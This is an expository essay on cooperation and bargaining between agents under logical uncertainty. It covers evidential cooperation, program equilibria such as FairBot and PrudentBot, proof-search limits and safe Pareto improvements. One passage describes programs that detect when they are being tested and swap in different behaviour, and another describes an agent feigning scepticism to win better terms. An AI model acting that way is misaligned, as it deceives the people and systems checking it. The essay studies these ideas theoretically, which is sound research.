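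What an agent says is also an output of its program, so talking doesn't by itself settle how the agent will act. Suppose Alice tells Bob that she will cooperate if he says "coconut". Bob now knows for certain that her program produces this sentence, but he still has to judge whether a program that produces it would cooperate if he said the word. His rules of thumb may suggest that it wouldn't. People can usually rely on each other's words because they share a language, have similar brains, and developed together under pressure to coordinate. Two unfamiliar programs may have no such history. If they meet repeatedly, however, a promise is easier to test than most conditional claims, because Bob can say "coconut" and see what Alice does.

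Another remedy is for Alice to occasionally commit at random. If Bob reciprocates, she has evidence against her pessimistic estimate, and the two can learn to cooperate. Random commitments have the same drawbacks as an inductor's random choices, and they can also disrupt existing cooperation, for example by provoking the other agent to defect. Alice also has to see Bob's response, so this doesn't help agents that never observe each other.

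Soto's preferred method, partly developed with Johannes Treutlein, is for agents to compare the rules that produced their estimates. It applies most directly when two agents who share a goal disagree about a third agent. Suppose A and B both want human happiness and are considering spending 1 unit of resources on paperclips. They hope that doing so would be evidence that C, a distant paperclip maximiser, will do something for human happiness that is worth 5 units to them. A thinks C has a 90% chance of doing so if they spend the unit and a 30% chance if they don't, so spending it adds an expected 3 units. B thinks the chances are 35% and 30%, so spending it adds an expected 0.25 units, less than the 1 unit they would spend.

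They cannot test these estimates on C, but they can test the rules that produce them on other mathematical questions and give more weight to the rules that do better. If A and B are logical inductors, there are two ways to do this.

- They can take the most successful traders from each market and combine their bets. This is cheap, but a trader may have done well only because its rivals were poor.
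- They can run a single market from the beginning, with all the traders from both and every mathematical fact that either has observed. This makes all the traders compete with each other, but it costs much more.

Both versions assume that rules which do well on questions with checkable answers will also do well on those without. This is reasonable, since all learning relies on something like it, but it can't be tested on the questions that matter here. A longer-running market may also learn what C will actually do. Spending the unit would then no longer be evidence about what C will do, which removes the reason for the trade.

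The method is harder to apply to Alice and Bob themselves. When a commenter asked for an example with near-copies in a prisoner's dilemma, Soto replied that the two sides would be asking slightly different questions. Alice wants to know how likely Bob is to cooperate if she does, while Bob wants to know how likely Alice is to cooperate if he does. They could still share their rules of thumb, but their interests conflict, so each might argue for whichever way of merging gives it a better deal.

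The disagreement matters less if capable agents tend to arrive at the same rules. Soto thinks a small set of rules might predict most of the mathematics that matters, in which case all sufficiently powerful agents would find it. But the number of possible interactions between programs grows exponentially with the programs' complexity, and the number of observations may grow more slowly. Agents would then have tested a shrinking share of their conditional beliefs. Soto's personal guess is that there is a 20% chance superintelligent agents would fail to coordinate for this reason, assuming that coordination is their only aim and leaving commitment races aside. The guess doesn't cover less capable agents, which have had less opportunity to converge.

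### Agreeing to follow an unfinished computation

Nesov's shared adjudicator avoids part of the problem. He uses "contract" to mean any computation whose results several agents follow, and an adjudicator is a contract that is itself an agent. The agents adopt the contract before they know what it will compute.

Suppose Alice and Bob have 10 units to divide and agree to follow an arbitration program that takes an hour to run. Each expects to get between 3 and 7 units. According to Nesov, the decision that matters is whether to adopt the program. An agent that waits for the answer and then decides whether to obey it has not adopted the program. Once both are committed, Alice only has to consider the answers the program might give, knowing that she and Bob will act on the same one. She no longer has to guess what Bob would do if she cooperated.

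Nesov also expects such contracts to prevent commitment races, which he sees as failures to establish lasting contracts. In the example, neither agent can tell during the hour whose demand the answer will favour.

Soto's problem can still arise when the agents decide whether to adopt the program. Alice has to judge whether Bob will adopt it if she does, and whether he will still follow it if it awards him only 3 units. This may be much easier than predicting everything Bob might do, especially if his code binds him to the program's answer. Nesov's proposal reduces how much the agents have to agree on, but they still need a way to coordinate on adopting the program.

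### Bargaining without contact

Beliefs about correlation can also affect how much agents are willing to do for each other. In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) considers agents in parts of the universe so far apart that they can never communicate or affect one another. They have different goals, but each cares about what happens everywhere. If an agent helps further the goals of others, this is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are helping to further its goals.

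Treutlein treats this situation as a bargaining problem, even though nobody negotiates, because there are many possible compromises and the agents all have to choose the same one. A solution that follows from plausible axioms might be a focal point, an option that each agent chooses because it expects the others to choose it. Treutlein thinks the Nash bargaining solution could be this focal point, with each agent's gain measured from what it would get without cooperating.

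In one of the paper's examples, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit either of them spends on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so if one of them spends x units on his goals, he gets √(2x).

| | Alice spends on Bob's goals | Bob spends on Alice's goals | Value to Alice | Value to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No cooperation** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |
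| **Nash solution** | 1.85 | 3.15 | 11.31 | 3.84 |

Bob gives up the 3.15 of his 5 units that did least for his goals, so he loses only 1.24 in value. Alice's 1.85 units are the first anyone has spent on his goals where she is, and they are worth 1.92 to him.

The Nash solution is not always stable when there are more than two players. In another example, three players get 3 each without cooperating and 4.33, 4.33 and 5.67 under the Nash solution. The third player gains the most, although it can do little for the other two. Those two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other. Agents that cannot communicate would then also have to guess which group the others will join.

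The example with Alice and Bob assumes that both know each other's resources and goals. In Treutlein's fuller model, each player knows only its own type, meaning its values and situation. All players start from the same prior probabilities over types, and each updates on its own type. With n players, the expected utility of a player of type t is:

what it does for itself + (n − 1) × the sum, over all types t′, of p(t′ | t) × what a player of type t′ does for type t

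Here p(t′ | t) is the probability that a player of type t assigns to any given other player being of type t′. When n is very large, what a player does for its own goals hardly matters. It gains from a compromise because players with other values do more for its goals, and it loses mainly because the many players who share its values do less for those goals.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* then examines what happens when there are two types, equally common overall, but each player thinks that others are more likely to share its own type. Let q be the probability that another player has the other type, and let p = 1 − q. If value grows with the square root of the resources spent, the Nash solution improves on no cooperation by a fraction √(p² + q²)/p − 1. The paper also gives a formula for logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources adds the same value. The two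 formulas give these gains:

| Chance that another player has the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

With square-root returns, as q falls, the gain falls roughly in proportion to q squared. A lower q makes help from the other type worth less in expectation and leads each type to do less for the other. With logarithmic returns and plenty of resources, each type gives up little by doing a lot for the other, so the gain falls more slowly.

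Greater doubt about whether players with other values decide similarly has the same effect as a lower q. Suppose half of the other players share an agent's values. The agent thinks that 90% of these players decide as it does, but only 30% of the rest. The players who decide as it does then make up 45% and 15% of all players, a ratio of three to one, as in the row for 25%. If players of the other type have the mirror-image beliefs and returns follow the square root, the gain measured over the players whose choices are correlated is 5.4% instead of 41%. If only 30% of each group decided as the agent does, the ratio would be one to one and the gain would stay at 41%.

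Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* gives an example of why relative correlation matters. Alice wants paperclips and can make 6 staples instead of one paperclip. Bob wants staples and can make one paperclip instead of one staple. Each thinks that its own cooperation makes the other 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate. A deal is possible only if the product of these two influences and the two exchange rates is above 1. Here it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, so no deal is possible.

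But suppose the universe contains huge numbers of agents like Alice and like Bob, and each also makes others of its own kind 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate. The main downside of cooperating is then that others with the same goals cooperate too, so we divide each agent's influence on the other kind by its influence on its own kind. The product becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.5, and a deal is possible. If the influence on one's own kind were 25 points instead of 20, the product would be 0.96 and no deal would be possible.

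So the difference between the two kinds of correlation is crucial. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, there may be little to gain from evidential cooperation, even in a universe full of similar agents.

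Soto's argument also challenges the assumption that all players start from the same prior. Two agents that agree on all the mathematics they have tested may still begin with different beliefs about how their choices are related. Treutlein acknowledges that without a common prior, the gains could be smaller or the analysis could fail completely. The model also leaves out uncertainty about which bargaining solution others will choose. Treutlein doubts that agents can first estimate the correlation and then bargain using that estimate, because they are trying to predict each other's decisions. An agent's commitment to respond in a certain way may change the estimate.

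### Does a sceptic get better terms?

In a simpler example from Finnveden, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can transfer any amount to Alice. Neither sees the other's choice first. Suppose they consider a deal in which Alice pays and Bob transfers a set amount, and each thinks that following it makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it. Alice expects to gain from following the deal if the transfer is above $2, and Bob expects to gain if it is below $2.50. At about $2.33, each expects to gain about 17 cents.

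In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden notes that an agent will accept worse terms the more influence it thinks it has, and supports this with a market analogy. If Alice thinks she can influence Bob, she cares more about what he does, much like a customer who badly wants what he is selling. This increases Bob's bargaining power.

Suppose Bob still thinks his influence is 50 points, both know each other's estimates, and they choose the transfer that gives them equal expected gains. Alice would then seem to get better terms if she doubted her own influence. This is an inference from Finnveden's conditions, which Finnveden doesn't state.

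| Alice's estimate of her influence | Lowest transfer worth accepting | Agreed transfer | Gain each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | $2.00 | $2.33 | $0.17 |
| 45 points | $2.22 | $2.41 | $0.09 |
| 40 points | $2.50 | No deal | $0 |

If Alice is mildly sceptical, she gets another 8 cents when both follow the deal, and the Nash solution moves in her favour, from $2.25 to $2.36. But she expects less from the deal, because she thinks her cooperation does less to bring about Bob's. If her influence is really 50 points, her doubts have made her better off. If Soto is right, though, there may be no correct figure to compare her estimate with.

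Complete scepticism about her influence would leave Alice with nothing. Finnveden imagines that Alice thinks she influences Bob, Bob thinks he influences Carol, and Carol thinks she influences Alice, by 50 percentage points in each case and with no influence in the other direction. Each can pay $1 to give $3 to either of the others. If Alice pays Bob, this suggests that Bob will pay Carol, which doesn't help Alice. But if Alice pays Carol, who thinks she can influence Alice, this suggests that Bob will likewise pay Alice, who thinks she can influence him. Paying Carol is therefore worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to Alice. Each agent has a reason to pay whoever claims influence over them, so an agent that denies having any influence gives the others no reason to pay it.

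Alice could also pretend to be more sceptical than she is. Bob would know she has a reason to, but he could not easily expose her, since her estimate may concern a condition that never comes true. If they have no contact, her claims make no difference, and Bob has to work out what an agent like her would believe. Bob has the same reason to be sceptical. If both lower their estimates from 50 points to 44, Alice needs at least $2.27 and Bob will transfer at most $2.20, so they lose a deal that both would have accepted at 50.

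## Can agents remove the uncertainty by proving things about each other?

Alice and Bob would not need to estimate their influence on each other if each could prove what the other will do. Game theorists study this possibility with program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before choosing a move. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, but in the 1980s R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had already described a program that achieves cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma.

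Their program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. With the usual payoffs, two players who both submit it get 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

This cooperation is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that the program will defect against a copy of itself whose code contains one extra comment, even though the comment doesn't change what the copy does. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld told Filan that even the order of the instructions matters. If one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate", both programs defect. The players therefore have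 to agree on the exact text beforehand.

### Two programs that look for proofs

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot that cooperates if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. FairBot applies this rule regardless of how its opponent's code is written. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.

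It is harder to predict what two FairBots will do, because each needs a proof about a program that is itself looking for a proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty a version of this question. About 95% predicted that the search would fail and the programs would defect.

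In fact, they cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this using Löb's theorem, which also explains why an agent took $5 instead of $10 in the 5-and-10 problem. The version from Barasz and colleagues works for two FairBots with different code. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate".

1. Suppose that P is provable. Then "the first program cooperates" and "the second program cooperates" are each provable too.
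2. The first program finds the proof about the second, so it cooperates. The second finds the proof about the first, so it cooperates as well.
3. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The axioms are strong enough to prove this from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. Each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates.

The two programs can use different axioms, as long as both sets are strong enough for this argument. This is consistent with the diagonal argument, because a FairBot that finds a proof of mutual cooperation then cooperates, instead of doing the opposite of what it proved.

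The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Two programs that cooperate unless they can prove that their opponent will defect end up defecting against each other, even though such a program seems friendlier than FairBot. The argument is the same as for FairBot, with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. Critch and colleagues describe both results as self-fulfilling prophecies.

FairBot also doesn't need to work out what would happen if its own program gave a different output, because it only checks for a proof and follows a fixed rule. The player who submits it does have to compare alternatives, but these are ordinary ones, since a different program would give the opponent different code to read. Oesterheld told Filan that this makes the problem less philosophical, though he thinks the relation between the player's point of view and the program's is still unsettled.

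FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against unconditional cooperators. Exploiting them may not always be wise because, as Oesterheld notes, a player could choose at random between submitting an unconditional cooperator and submitting a program that punishes anyone who would exploit one.

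### How long do the proofs have to be?

FairBot as defined above may have to search forever, so it is not a program anyone could run. Critch's version checks only proofs of up to k characters and defects if it finds none. Löb's theorem does not apply directly to a limited search, but Critch proved a version that does. This version implies that two such programs cooperate if their limits are large enough, even if the limits and the code differ.

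Nobody has worked out how large the limits must be, and Levine lists this as an open problem even for two copies of the program using one specified proof system. Checking every possible text in alphabetical order would also take time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the programs could check the known proof of mutual cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second, but this helps only when that proof applies to the opponent.

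A program that reaches its limit has to act without an answer. Consider the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. If it can only check proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because any proof of the defection is longer than that. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects. FairBot makes the opposite mistake when it defects against a cooperative opponent whose code is too complicated for it to analyse.

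Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved what happens when FairBot meets this friendlier-looking program and both have the same limit. Critch and colleagues had conjectured the answer but could not prove it. The new proof uses a proof system in which the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" play the same role.

1. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
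2. FairBot looks for a proof that the other program cooperates, while the other looks for a proof that FairBot defects. Each statement turns into the other when the symbols are exchanged, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and the other program would defect. This is impossible, because FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects.
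4. Both searches therefore fail. FairBot defects and gets 3, while the other program cooperates and gets 0.

FairBot has its opponent's complete code, and the opponent does cooperate, but FairBot cannot prove this within its search limit. The opponent cooperates only because its own proof search fails, and proving that a search of k characters fails may take more than k characters. Both programs are left with logical uncertainty, and their searches are equally long. FairBot gets the better result because it defects when uncertain, while its opponent cooperates when uncertain.

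The programs do not need to prove that cooperation is certain. Critch and colleagues describe a version that looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability q itself. If q is 95%, two such programs both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

Agents do need to see the parts of each other's code that determine their moves. Suppose each player could always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes a different move. Duclaux and colleagues prove that equilibria without randomisation then have the same outcomes as in the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both programs defect. Such replacements could be possible if the players test each other's programs only on certain inputs and the programs can detect when they are being tested.

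### Simulating instead of proving

Oesterheld's alternative needs no proofs. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates its opponent's program playing against it and copies the resulting move. When two of these programs meet, the ε chance of stopping at each step prevents endless mutual simulation. The last simulation in the chain cooperates and every program above it copies this move, so both players cooperate.

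With the usual payoffs, a player who always defects against this program gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. If ε is 5%, this is 1.1, compared with 2 for cooperating. Defecting is better than cooperating only if ε is above 1/2. A smaller ε makes the program harder to exploit but the chain longer, and Oesterheld agreed with Filan that most of this computation is wasted. A compiler that recognised the pattern could compute the result without running the whole chain.

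These methods would be of limited use if they worked only when both players chose the same one. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) examines whether four such programs cooperate with each other.

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| FairBot | It can prove that the opponent cooperates |
| Conditional FairBot | It can prove that if it cooperates, the opponent does too |
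| PrudentBot | It can prove that the opponent cooperates with it and would probably defect against an unconditional defector |
| Simulating program | Always with probability ε, and otherwise if the opponent does in the simulation |

Every pair of these programs cooperates and forms an equilibrium, except for some pairings of PrudentBot with a simulating program. A simulating program with an ε of 5% defects against an unconditional defector only 95% of the time. A PrudentBot that requires defection at least 90% of the time will cooperate with it, but one that requires 99% will not. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is incompatible with all four.

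FairBot and the simulating program cooperate for much the same reason as two FairBots. FairBot cooperates if it is provable that the simulating program cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program does too, either outright or by copying FairBot's move. So if the simulating program's cooperation is provable, the program does cooperate, and Löb's theorem implies that its cooperation is provable.

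Agents can therefore cooperate robustly without having identical code or fully simulating each other. Two near-twins can cooperate even if no single calculation determines both their choices, as long as each looks for the right kind of proof and can find it. But before the players submit their programs, each must still judge whether the other will submit one that looks for such proofs, and Soto's doubts about such estimates also apply here.

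### Which agreement should they prove?

In the prisoner's dilemma, program games allow many agreements besides the obvious one, mutual cooperation. In one of Oesterheld's examples, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the usual payoffs, the first gets 1.2 and the second 2.4. Both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, so programs that punish any departure from this arrangement can keep it stable.

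Löb's theorem doesn't help agents choose between such agreements. In the demand game, suppose Alice's program writes 6 if it can prove that Bob's writes 4, and Bob's writes 4 if it can prove that Alice's writes 6. By the FairBot argument, both proof searches succeed if their limits are large enough. But the same argument applies to programs written for an equal split, or for a split that gives Bob 6.

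If the programs aim for different splits, the proofs they search for don't exist. Suppose Alice's program aims for 6 for Alice and 4 for Bob, Bob's aims for 5 each, and each program writes 9 if its search fails. Bob's program never writes 4 and Alice's never writes 5, so both searches fail, both programs write 9, and Alice and Bob get nothing.

Some agents choose by trying to prove which of their moves earns more. In a 2010 LessWrong discussion, Slepnev remarked that even slightly unequal payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma put such agents "back to square one". His remark was not about FairBot, which ignores payoffs. Two identical agents of this kind rely on a proof that their moves will match, and they lose that proof when unequal payoffs give them different decisions. To prove that such an agent will cooperate, one would also have to prove that it won't find a proof that defecting earns more.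 This amounts to proving that its axioms are consistent, which can't be done using those axioms alone.

Other participants proposed an agent that cooperates as soon as it has proved that cooperating earns more than defecting. Slepnev thought this would probably work, but only because its designer had already decided which move to favour. With many possible deals, the designer would first have to decide which one was fair, which he considered a separate problem from enforcing the deal. He also argued that if a payoff-maximising program could play every game well against itself, its results would define a uniquely fair outcome for every bargain. He thought it very unlikely that such a program exists.

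### A guaranteed minimum

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask how much two programs can reduce the losses that result when they demand different deals. In their example, Alice and Bob each have an AI assistant to schedule a meeting between them, and they meet only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| | Bob's assistant: Slot 1 | Bob's assistant: Slot 2 | Bob's assistant: Slot 3 |
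|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice's assistant: Slot 1** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice's assistant: Slot 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice's assistant: Slot 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Alice thinks Bob's program either always chooses Slot 2, or chooses Slot 2 unless her program is exactly "always Slot 1", in which case it chooses Slot 1. If she submits "always Slot 1", she gets 3 if Bob's program chooses Slot 1 and 0 otherwise. No other program can get her more than 1, so she should submit "always Slot 1" if she thinks the chance that Bob's program will respond with Slot 1 is more than one in three. If Bob reasons the same way, both submit inflexible programs and the meeting never happens.

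The proposed remedy is to add a renegotiation step to each program.

1. The programs work out what would happen if both followed their original instructions.
2. If that outcome is wasteful, each names a set of alternatives it would accept, all at least as good for both players. The set can depend on the other player's program.
3. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap that the players cannot improve on within it without making one of them worse off.
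4. If the sets do not overlap, or only one program can renegotiate, both follow their original instructions.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to use a program of this kind that guarantees each of them at least the value of their own least preferred efficient deal. A deal is efficient if no alternative is better for one player without being worse for the other. Here the efficient deals are Slots 1 and 2, so each player gets at least 1.

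Alice is willing to do this because she can accept alternatives that raise Bob's payoff to 1 but no higher. She gives him no more than he would get from his worst efficient deal, so he has no new reason to bargain harder. If she also accepted outcomes that gave Bob more, he might refuse her favourite outcome in the hope of getting one of those. The guarantee cannot be higher in general, because some players have beliefs that give them no reason to offer more.

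Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, set out the main conditions in plainer terms. Together with those in the original paper, they include the following:

- The players commit independently, and neither treats its own commitment as important evidence about the other's.
- Each player can read the other's program and rely on the other to use it.
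- Both know all the payoffs and all the programs that the other could submit.
- Each is certain that the other will not bargain harder because of its willingness to renegotiate.
- If accepting more alternatives leaves a player's expected payoff unchanged, it accepts them.

The first condition rules out evidential cooperation. The fourth is plausible because the other player gains nothing by bargaining harder, but an agent that punishes any sign of flexibility would violate it.

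The value of the guarantee depends on the game. In the demand game, a split of 10 and 0 is efficient, so each side's least preferred efficient deal gives it nothing, and two programs that both demand 9 may still get nothing. The guarantee is valuable when a failed bargain is worse than any deal. If incompatible demands started a war in which each side lost 20 units, the guarantee would spare each side at least that loss. Macé and colleagues give the example of two powers that would each rather give in to any demand than be annihilated. Neither knows beforehand what the other's program will demand. The guarantee limits how much each can lose by guessing wrong, but it doesn't determine who gets the better deal.

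### Choosing what to learn before committing

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) sets out a broader model in which agents need not commit at the same time, maximise expected payoffs, be able to read each other's source code, or have accurate beliefs about each other. It keeps the assumptions that commitments are fully credible and that there is no private information, and it leaves out reputation by considering only two agents.

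In the model, T is the first time at which both agents know which program each has committed to. After T, the programs exchange demands and state what they will do if the bargain fails. If the final demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each agent takes its outside option, such as walking away or fighting.

Before T, an agent can do three things. It can commit to part of its future behaviour, for example by promising never to accept less than half or by handing the decision to a successor with a particular decision theory. It can open or close a channel through which it would learn about the other agent's commitments. Or it can prepare by thinking longer or by developing ways to make more complicated commitments.

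In DiGiovanni's example of a conditional commitment, Alice's program demands the whole resource if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept. Otherwise it insists on at least 50% and fights if they disagree. If Bob's program always insists on 70%, the two fight even though each can see exactly what the other has committed to. If Bob's program would provably give in to any firm demand, Alice gets everything, so an agent whose concessions are easy to prove may do worse than one whose response is hard to work out. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, provable cooperation helps against FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will.

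Closing a channel can protect an agent that is not yet ready to commit. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet credibly commit to it. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, but only if he expects this to influence her. Alice can try to show him that it won't by closing her channel until she is ready. Bob may do the same, and both may then commit to incompatible demands, as in a commitment race.

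Before T, each agent is uncertain which commitments the other will make, and may have a reason not to find out. By T, each knows the other's commitments but may still be logically uncertain about what the other's program will demand. A proof could remove that uncertainty, but by then an agent can use a proof only if its program already includes an instruction to look for one.
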